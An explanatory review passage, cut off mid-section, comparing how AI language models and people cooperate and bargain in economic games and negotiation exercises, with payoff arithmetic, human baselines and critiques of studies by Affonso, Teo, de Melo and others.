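# Cooperation and Win-Win Bargaining by AI Models Compared with People

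## What counts as cooperation or a win-win deal, and how is it tested?

A language model is an AI system that learns from text to produce text and can take actions when it has access to tools. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks over several steps, such as buying goods, settling a complaint or negotiating a contract. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Some agents already spend their principals' money. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites Perplexity's shopping assistant, which completes purchases for its users, and new marketplaces where AI agents act for both buyers and sellers.

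Researchers have used two kinds of exercise to test whether AI agents deal with others as people do. Economic games have short rules, choices that are easy to count, and decades of human results for comparison. Affonso's study, for example, tested 25 models on 38 such games. Negotiation exercises are closer to working life. Two sides receive private instructions and exchange messages until they agree or give up. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted business-school cases of this kind for models.

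### Cooperation, generosity and joint gain

People use the word "cooperative" for three kinds of behavior that are treated separately in these exercises. In a social dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate, so cooperating means giving up a private advantage. When players divide a fixed sum, a generous player loses every dollar they give away, without changing the total. Negotiators create joint gain when they find terms that make the total larger.

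The difference between being generous and creating value matters most when an agent bargains with someone else's money. A supplier's agent that takes 5% off the price at the first request gives away the supplier's money without creating any value. An agent that holds firm on price but discovers that the buyer would gladly pay for faster delivery has created value, even if its messages read as stubborn. Cooperation in a social dilemma can also harm outsiders, as when two sellers cooperate with each other by keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

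### Four games and how people play them

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Affonso used, both receive 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so a player who cares only about points defects. Two such players earn 2 points in total, instead of the 6 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

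People cooperate a good deal more than that. The usual benchmark is a 37% cooperation rate in one-shot games, which the same two people play only once. Affonso takes the figure from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same average among University of Nottingham students, who cooperated in 2.96 of 8 one-shot games. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a more varied group, cooperated in 3.91 of those games, or 49%.

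The 37% figure is an average across games with different payoffs, and the players were mostly students. Among the Nottingham students, the cooperation rate ranged from 28% in some games to 49% in another. Mengel found that risk, the loss a player suffers by cooperating alone, explains the variation across one-shot games better than temptation, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. When Gächter and colleagues re-analysed Mengel's data using only games in which mutual cooperation yields the largest total payoff, the effect of risk largely disappeared. In their own experiments, cooperation rose most reliably with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

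Gächter and colleagues' measures give a closer human benchmark for Affonso's game, which uses scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. The temptation to defect on a cooperator is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.40, the risk of cooperating alone is (1 − 0)/1 = 1.00, and the gain from mutual cooperation is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. One of the eight games in their study has similar values of 0.38, 0.90 and 0.60. In that game, 38% of the students cooperated, as did 40% of the online workers who played all eight games and 53% of those who played it alone. A model that cooperates half the time in a single round is therefore within the range of ordinary human groups, though above the standard figure.

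Few comparisons are this careful about the human data. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between models and people, classes the human figure of 37% in an early study of GPT-3.5 by Brookins and DeBacker as a "literature anchor", meaning that it came from earlier publications. The age of the human data may also matter a little. Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* describes a synthesis of 511 American experiments, which found that cooperation among young adults rose from 0.38 in 1956 to 0.46 in 2017.

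Repeating the game gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because the partner can respond to a defection in the next round. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate with those who cooperate and stop cooperating with those who don't, a strategy that requires keeping the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when the experimenters shuffled the partners.

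In theory, players lose this reason to cooperate when they know which round is the last. Suppose both players know that the game lasts ten rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so each player does better by defecting in that round, as in a one-shot game. Both can foresee this in round nine. Since their choices in round nine won't change what happens in round ten, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it predicts no cooperation at all.

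The argument depends on a known last round. If another round always follows with probability 0.75, two players who cooperate until somebody defects can each expect 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 points. A player who defects immediately gets 5 points, then 1 point in each of an average of three later rounds, for an expected total of 8. With these payoffs, players can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.

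People cooperate less when they know when a game will end, as the theory predicts, but the drop is much smaller than predicted. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports human cooperation of 37.64% when the game continued with probability 0.75 and 21.43% when players knew it would last four rounds. The expected length is four rounds in both cases, so the difference comes from knowing when the game ends, not from playing longer. In the last round of games with a known length, human cooperation typically settles between 10% and 20%, according to Affonso. A model that stops cooperating entirely in the last round therefore matches the theory, while one that mostly keeps cooperating departs from both the theory and the usual human pattern.

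The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. Each token contributed returns 2 tokens to the group but only 0.5 to the contributor. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20 tokens. If one player free rides while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15. People contribute 37.7% of their endowments on average, a figure Affonso cites from Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (2003), a meta-analysis of 27 studies and 711 groups. Zelmer found that contributions rise when each token returns more, when players can communicate and when the group stays together, and that they fall when participants have played before or start with unequal endowments. Letting agents talk before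 they choose therefore makes cooperation more likely in a test, for people as well as models.

The ultimatum game tests how two players divide a sum that neither can increase. The proposer offers the responder a share of, say, $10. If the responder accepts an offer of $4, the proposer keeps $6; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% and a rejection rate of 16.2%. Individual results vary widely, and the paper mentions a mean offer of 26% from one small group in Peru and 51% from another in Japan. An offer of 40% doesn't by itself show generosity, because the proposer may value fairness or may simply fear a refusal.

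In the trust game, two players can enlarge a sum of money and must also divide it. A sender with 10 dollars passes on some of it, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. Affonso, citing a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin, reports that people on average send about 50% and return about 37% of the tripled sum. At those rates, a sender who passes on 5 dollars gets back 5.55 and ends with 10.55. The sender breaks even when the receiver returns one third, so the average gain is small, and the receiver keeps most of the money the experimenter adds.

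### What a deal is worth

Either side in a negotiation can walk away, so a deal's value to each side depends on how it compares with that side's outside option, the best it can get without an agreement. Negotiation teachers call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The outside option sets the reservation price, the worst price a party can accept without being better off walking away. If a seller's reservation price is 60 and a buyer's is 100, both gain from any price in between. That range is the bargaining zone, or ZOPA ("zone of possible agreement").

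A party's surplus is what it gains beyond its outside option. At a price of 75, the buyer's surplus is 100 − 75 = 25 and the seller's is 75 − 60 = 15. The joint gain is the sum, 40, and the buyer's share of it is 25/40, or 62.5%. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. With a buyer's reservation price *b*, a seller's reservation price *s* and an agreed price *p*, the surpluses are *b* − *p* and *p* − *s*, which add up to *b* − *s* whatever the price. So when price is the only issue, haggling decides how the joint gain is split, and the parties can lose joint gain only by failing to agree. If *s* is higher than *b*, there is no bargaining zone, and the right outcome is no deal.

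Both parties can gain more from a deal when it covers several issues that they value differently. For example, a buyer and a supplier have settled the price and are discussing delivery and payment dates. Early delivery is worth 40 to the buyer and costs the supplier 10. Early payment is worth 40 to the supplier and costs the buyer 10. If they meet halfway on both issues, each has a net gain of 20 − 5 = 15. If each grants the other's wish in full, each has a net gain of 40 − 10 = 30.

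| Terms | Buyer | Supplier | Joint gain | Fraction of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither early delivery nor early payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Halfway on both | 15 | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| Early delivery only | 40 | −10 | 30 | 50% |
| Both in full | 30 | 30 | 60 | 100% |

Meeting halfway divides the gain equally but reaches only half of the possible joint gain. Granting both wishes in full is a win-win deal in the strict sense, because it raises the joint gain by trading issues that the parties value differently and leaves both better off. The example also shows why joint gain and share need separate scores. If the supplier accepts the full exchange only with an extra 10 on the price, the buyer gets 20 and the supplier 40. The buyer's share falls to one third, but the buyer still gets more than the 15 it would get by meeting halfway. Zhu and colleagues call increasing the joint gain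 "value creation" and securing a share of it "value claiming", and score them as the "total pie" and the "pie share".

Sometimes no trade is necessary because the parties want the same thing. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, describe the sale of a web domain. The buyer needs it urgently for a product launch but hides the deadline. The seller would also like a quick sale but is careful not to seem eager. Neither would have to give anything up to agree on a fast closing date.

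### Why people miss win-win deals

Negotiators often miss even shared interests. Thompson and Hrebec's 1996 meta-analysis of 32 studies found, as Yang and Nyarko report, that in one in five agreements the parties wanted the same outcome on an issue but settled on a different one. One cause is the fixed-pie error, the assumption that whatever one side wins the other must lose. In the delivery-and-payment example, someone who makes this error treats the supplier's wish for early payment as a demand to resist, and never asks what the supplier would give in return. Yang and Nyarko cite work by Thompson and Hastie in which the error persisted even as negotiators learned that the other side shared some of their interests or ranked the issues differently.

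Negotiators can also have good reason to withhold information. If a buyer reveals that early delivery is worth 40, the supplier may charge 39 for it. Yang and Nyarko observe that disclosure benefits both parties but exposes only the one who discloses to exploitation, so both hold back and end up worse off. Good deals are also hard to find because a contract with a dozen interdependent terms has more combinations than most people can search.

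Training and a well-structured exercise may narrow the gap. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of MBA students negotiate a job offer at the end of a negotiation course, and the pairs averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale of joint gain. These students are a more demanding baseline than untrained people, so a model that scores below them might still do better than an untrained group.

### Why a perfect score can be the wrong standard

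Even skilled, sensible bargainers cannot always capture the whole joint gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their reservation price private, and neither can be sure at the outset that a worthwhile trade exists, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every trade that would benefit both. The exceptions require an outsider to put in money or somebody to take part at an expected loss. Buyers gain by understating what they would pay and sellers gain by overstating what they need, so they sometimes fail to agree even when a worthwhile trade exists.

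A standard example shows the size of the loss. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Each side names one price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out in the same year, the buyer bids two thirds of the value plus 8⅓, and the seller asks two thirds of the cost plus 25. A buyer with a value of 60 bids about 48 and a seller with a cost of 50 asks about 58, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of 10. They trade only when value exceeds cost by 25 or more. Over all possible pairs, the two sides realise 27/32 of the available gain, about 84%, and no voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better in this case.

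Bergemann and colleagues use the theorem to explain why even their strongest models left some gains unrealised. That explanation is reasonable when values are private, but it doesn't cover a pair that misses the full exchange of delivery and payment after both sides have openly said what each is worth to them. The theorem also assumes that players misstate their values whenever doing so benefits them. Two agents that told each other their real limits and split the difference would complete every worthwhile trade, and a test that measured only joint gain would rate them above any shrewd human pair. But either agent would do badly against a counterpart that learned its limit and hid its own.

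### Who plays whom, and how to score it

The choice of opponent affects the result. In self-play, a model bargains with a copy of itself. Zhu and colleagues call this mirror-play and use it to measure how much joint gain a model can create. The natural human comparison is two people bargaining with each other. Self-play overstates the value of habits that work only when both sides have them, such as opening with an even split or revealing the worst deal one would accept.

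Cross-play sets different models against each other and shows which ends up with the larger share. A cooperation rate from cross-play depends on the opponent as much as on the model, because a conditional cooperator that meets a steady defector will soon defect too. Affonso and others therefore add scripted opponents, such as tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Human-model play is closest to a firm's agent dealing with a customer or a supplier's sales staff, but it is slow and expensive, so samples are small. Zhu and colleagues collected over 25,000 transcripts of models bargaining with models and 167 sessions that involved people.

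The games are usually scored by the cooperation rate, the number of cooperative choices divided by all choices. This rate doesn't reflect when an agent defects, which would matter to a long-term business partner. In a ten-round game, an agent that defects only in the last round scores 90%, and so does one that defects only in round three.

Negotiation tests need several scores because an agent can easily raise one while lowering another. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. It is informative only where a bargaining zone exists. Without one, every agreement leaves at least one side worse off than no deal, and testers include such cases to see whether a model will walk away. Joint gain as a fraction of the maximum measures how much of the available value the two sides found together, and each party's share measures how that value was divided. An agent can improve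 its average share by closing only the easy deals, so Bergemann and colleagues compute an agent's earnings both over all negotiations and over only those that end in agreement.

The remaining test is whether an agent ever accepts a deal worse than walking away. Bergemann and colleagues treat this as a failure that a good average cannot offset. An agent that accepts every proposal would have a perfect deal rate and, in many exercises, a respectable joint gain, but it could leave the party it represents worse off than with no deal.

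## Do AI models cooperate as often as people do?

It depends on the model. In a study Affonso published in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The usual figure for people is 37%. Affonso ran 51,906 trials of 38 games with 25 models from seven developers. In each trial, a model read the rules in plain words, then made a choice each round after seeing the full history of the game. Letters such as J and F stood in for "cooperate" and "defect". Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated this from the start.

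The models differed much less in games that mostly reward matching the other player's choice, where their success rates ranged from 62% to 85%. Affonso attributes this pattern to developers all training on much the same mathematics and logic, but each then shaping its models' conduct in its own way. On this view, the best predictor of how often a model cooperates is which developer made it.

### What the rates measure

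The main cooperation rates combine results from ten games, although a figure in the paper presents them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma. Four of the games are versions of that dilemma and three are public goods games. The others include the El Farol bar problem, in which each player decides whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only when it is less than 60% full. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma means giving up a private advantage for the group, but neither choice in the bar problem does this, so it is unclear what a cooperation rate means there.

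The human figure of 37% comes from one-shot games, whereas the models played repeated ones. In the human experiments with repeated games mentioned earlier, cooperation ranged from 21% to 56%. Anthropic's four frontier models, at 69% to 72%, are above that range. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (53.7%) and GPT-5.4 (48.4%) are within it, so exceeding 37% doesn't show that they are more cooperative than people.

The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly smaller and cheaper models played one another, themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials for each pairing in each game. The nine frontier models played only the scripted opponents, once each. Most of the models are conditional cooperators, so their opponents' choices affected how often they cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated just before 72% of its choices, compared with 50% for Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.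 If Opus 4.6 had faced Haiku's mix of partners and responded at its own recorded rates, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time after the first round instead of 68%. Haiku's rate was 37%, so the gap between them would shrink from 31 points to 12. Opus 4.6 was partly responsible for its partners' cooperation, since a script such as tit-for-tat cooperates more with a cooperator. Still, the data only weakly support Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative.

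Even among the 16 models that all played one another, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 56.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so differences in opponents can't explain the whole spread.

A model's developer predicts its cooperation less well than Affonso suggests. Anthropic's six models average 60%, Google's six 35% and OpenAI's eight 30%, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Across all 25 models, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in the published rates, but sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Dividing the models into nine frontier models and 16 others accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% by chance. The two sets also faced different opponents, so nobody can tell from these data how much of that 36% comes from the models' size and how much from the test.

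Cooperation rates change from one model version to the next, but not in a steady direction. Affonso reports a 33-fold fall at OpenAI, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, comparing the smallest model tested in each generation. Among OpenAI's larger models, the rate fell from 53.7% (GPT-4.1) to 23.0% (GPT-5.3), then rose to 48.4% (GPT-5.4). Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the paper's figures, a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see its agent's defections rise from about 50% to 94% of choices, which is slightly less than double, not the 33-fold increase Affonso warns of. A long-term supplier would still notice the difference, and a firm that changes models can't assume that its agent will behave as before.

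A cooperative model doesn't necessarily ask for less when it bargains. In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Affonso found that when models played one another in bargaining games, they demanded between 32% and 51% on average, regardless of how often they cooperated. Cooperation and bargaining demands may still be partly related, since OpenAI's newest models also demanded more than Anthropic's. But a firm would be unwise to judge how an agent will bargain over price from its record in the prisoner's dilemma.

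### What happens in the last round

Affonso's round-by-round results show differences that the overall rates hide. Each figure below is the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
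| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, and Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were within two points of that. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round nine, but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano defected almost always from the start. By Affonso's benchmark, people cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, less than the Claude models but more than Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 Nano.

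In the table, Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round ten as in round nine, and throughout the game it nearly always copied its partner's last move. Its 57% therefore mostly reflects how many of the scripts were still cooperating at that point. It kept reciprocating as if more rounds were to come. This is a simpler description than Affonso's, which suggests that Anthropic's models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself. Affonso acknowledges that the models may simply not apply backward induction, and that the experiment can't tell the two explanations apart.

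A counterpart who knows it faces Opus 4.6 has a good chance of exploiting it by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, while a counterpart who faces Gemini 3 Pro should expect Gemini to do this to them. GPT-4.1, whose average was close to Gemini 3 Pro's, also stopped cooperating almost entirely at the end, so this behavior isn't limited to Google's models.

### Do models repeat the textbook?

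*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Po Han Teo's May 2026 review of 15 comparisons, offers a general theory of how models and people differ. People can't do all the calculation that game theory prescribes, so they rely on rules of thumb and feelings about fairness, and depart from the theoretical solution in regular ways. Teo writes a human choice as the theoretical solution plus a correction, δ. In Teo's theory, a model's δ is close to zero in a famous game because the model retrieves a solution it learned from textbooks and exam answers in its training text, instead of calculating one. In an unfamiliar game, it would have to calculate, and would make errors unlike human ones.

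The review contains less evidence than its length suggests. Teo relied on the studies' abstracts for the size of most differences, but abstracts seldom state it, and two of the listed studies had no human players. The only cooperation rates Teo could extract were 65% for GPT-3.5 and 37% for people. Teo sees a consistent pattern across the studies, in which models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. But in the prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium is to defect, so a more cooperative model is farther from equilibrium.

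That 65% already fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that models will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The spread in Affonso's results is a harder problem. The prisoner's dilemma is probably the most famous game in game theory, and all 25 models presumably learned from text that explains it. Yet GPT-5 Nano played roughly as the theory predicts, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than most people do. Opus 4.6 played something close to tit-for-tat, which it may have retrieved from textbooks that praise the strategy for winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. But the theory doesn't predict whether a model will retrieve defection or tit-for-tat, and that is most of what needs explaining. Retrieval better explains why models play coordination games so similarly.

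In a second paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in a ten-round public goods game. Versions further trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start than the raw versions, which had only learned from general text. If this holds more widely, developers could start from similar text and, through later training, still produce models that differ greatly in how much they cooperate.

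The same experiment supports a weaker form of the retrieval theory. Human contributions typically start near half of the endowment and then decline as players see others free ride. The Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. Like people, the models cooperated more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. But they didn't defect in the last round, even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that they pick a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and keep it, without working through the rounds. That may be true of Qwen 2.5, which dates from 2024, but it doesn't describe Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-4.1, whose cooperation collapsed when the theory of known endings predicts it would.

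### Wording and framing

In the first of these two papers, Teo proposed rewording the game to test whether a model retrieves its answers. If it does, the new wording should change its play more than it changes people's. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories, goals and personalities in the prompts but didn't run those conditions at scale, so the 25 rates describe behavior under one bare, neutral wording and may not hold under others. In a 2024 experiment by Lorè and Heydari, listed in Teo's review, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to how the researchers framed several social dilemmas. The experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have responded less.

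Two studies from October 2026 reused the designs of experiments with people, so their results can be compared directly. In one, the models largely ignored a piece of information that strongly affects human players. In the other, some models reacted far more strongly than people did to a description of their partner.

In a 2022 prisoner's dilemma experiment, shuffling partners halved people's cooperation, to 28.5%, but five small open models showed no such drop when told that their partners would change. Raina Gao and Tristan Raffo had the models play 100 rounds with the same payoffs for *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma 7B's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more when the prompt said that partners would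 change, with Phi Mini MoE rising from 28% to 50%.

This comparison has some weaknesses. The prompt told each model that it was a human decision-maker with limited ability to work out the best strategy, and this framing could have strongly influenced its choices. The "changing" partner was actually an agent without memory, and Qwen met so little defection that it never had to respond to any. Qwen scored 300 points per game, against an average of 212 for people with fixed partners, but it would have scored nothing against a partner that always defected.

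Some models reacted strongly to a short description of their partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as an investment game with a "green" and a "blue" project. The prompt first described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown. The partner was a script that played either generously or exploitatively and showed facial expressions that matched cooperative or competitive aims. The human data come from 711 people who took part in an earlier experiment with the same design, reported by de Melo, Terada and Santos (2021) in *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*.

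A single line about a partner's reputation can influence how an AI agent treats that partner, whether or not the line is accurate. The effect can last even through 19 rounds of generous behavior, which should outweigh the description. In the last round with a generous partner, people cooperated 57% of the time if they had read that the partner was cooperative and 47% if they had read that it was competitive. For GPT-4o, the figures were 98% and 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time under either description, but the effect persists in newer models. Over the whole game, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash together cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive.

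### What "as people do" can mean

A model might match people in how often it cooperates on average, in how much cooperation varies between individuals, or in how it responds to a partner. Only the average has to match to forecast the overall level of cooperation. A researcher who uses copies of a model in place of human participants also needs the copies to vary as much as people do. A firm that sends an agent to deal with one supplier at a time should care most about whether the agent responds to a partner as people do.

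Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, showed that a model can come close to people on the first and fail to match them on the others. In June 2026 they ran nine open models through a large experiment designed for people, in which each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbors at once. One network was a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbors each, and in the other, players had between 2 and 16 neighbors. The nine models differed greatly, and they chose Meta's Llama 4 for the full comparison because its average on the grid was closest to the human average. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation across individual players, in percentage points.

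| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbors | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Grid, changing neighbors | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, fixed neighbors | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Uneven, changing neighbors | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Llama 4's averages were within ten points of the human ones, and its cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as people's did. Its individual players varied much less than people did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbors, and even there the match was poor. Simulated players who each cooperated at random with the same probability, set to the human average, reproduced the distribution of human behavior slightly better than Llama 4 did. Giving the agents a background, such as being a student, or varying the randomness of the model's output made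 little difference.

Llama 4 also responded to its neighbors differently from people, who were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had just done so. On the grid with fixed neighbors, Llama 4 agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbors cooperated. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with random players, the results matched people's more closely in some ways, but the agents still didn't respond to their neighbors as people do.

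The models that de Melo and colleagues tested in 2026 responded to their partner's strategy in the same direction as people, but far more strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which reason at length before they answer, cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with exploitative ones, a difference of 73.5 points. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020) reports a difference of about 31 points among 321 people, in an experiment with the same payoffs and partner scripts but no reputations. Other factors aside, the partner's strategy accounted for 84% of the variation in the models' cooperation, against 18% in the human study of 2021. Comparing these shares exaggerates the contrast, because copies of a model differ less from one another than people do, which leaves less variation for anything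 other than strategy to explain. Comparing the differences in cooperation rates avoids this problem. The models also had to explain each choice, which may have affected their play.

A stronger response can be less profitable. The exploitative script, known as an extortion strategy, cooperates just often enough to make giving in worthwhile. De Melo and Terada describe it as cooperating with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation and 0.538 after it has exploited its partner, and otherwise defecting. Against a player who always cooperates, it settles at cooperating about 64% of the time. That player gets 5 points when the script cooperates and 2 when it defects, or about 3.9 per round, while the script gets 5.7. If the player always defects, both sides get 3, so resisting loses the player about 0.9 points a round and the script 2.7. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues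 human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that people also refused to cooperate fully with extortionate partners, which reduced their own earnings and reduced their partners' even more. Refusing can be worthwhile if the other side might change its behavior in response. These scripts never did, so the three models gave up points without gaining anything, as a firm's agent might when holding out against a counterpart who will not compromise.

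With generous partners, the same three models behaved similarly until the last round. Their average cooperation rates over all partners ranged from 52.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 games, Gemini 3 Flash in 55 (61%) and GPT-5.2 in none. People in the same position cooperated in 171 of 329 games (52%), far above Affonso's human benchmark for a last round. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to the human rate, but its choices depended heavily on the partner's reputation and facial expression. When the partner's reputation was unknown, it cooperated in all ten games if the partner had a neutral face and in only two of ten if the face was competitive. People cooperated 47% and 45% of the time in those two conditions.

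## Does stronger reasoning make models less cooperative, and what restores cooperation?

Several reasoning models free ride where simpler models cooperate, but others cooperate readily, and the right rules can get even self-interested agents to cooperate. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The concern is that a model able to solve hard mathematics will also work out that it can gain by defecting. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models within the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families and found that reasoning models can cooperate less.

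### Free riding in groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, June 2025) reported a similar gap in a public goods game where players also decide whether to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joins one of two groups, only one of which lets its members reward and punish each other. Each agent then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the members share it equally. If all seven agents join the same group, each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the contributor.

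Members of the group with sanctions get another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. A reward costs the giver 1 token and adds 1 to the recipient, while a punishment costs 1 and removes 3. Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes or uses sanctions. Enforcement creates a second dilemma because everyone benefits from it but only the enforcer pays.

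The human figures below come from the 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach on which the design is based. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | close to 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
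| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

All four non-reasoning models contributed more than any of OpenAI's reasoning models. Only Llama 3.3 matched people, and it did so mostly through rewards, whereas people mostly punished.

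However, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, so the trend is uncertain. Despite contributing more, the agents at high effort earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, partly because each punishment destroys 4 tokens.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues required every agent to justify its choices and used GPT-4o to sort the justifications. Agents in groups that became more cooperative gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than agents in groups where cooperation collapsed, and wrote more often about influencing the others, for instance through sanctions. Agents in the collapsing groups appealed more often to the Nash equilibrium (by 32 points), an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, and to the advantages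 of free riding (by 28 points). The main example of collapse was o1-mini, so these contrasts may describe that model better than reasoning models in general. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini failed differently, by contributing a fixed amount of around 10 tokens.

### When helping costs nothing

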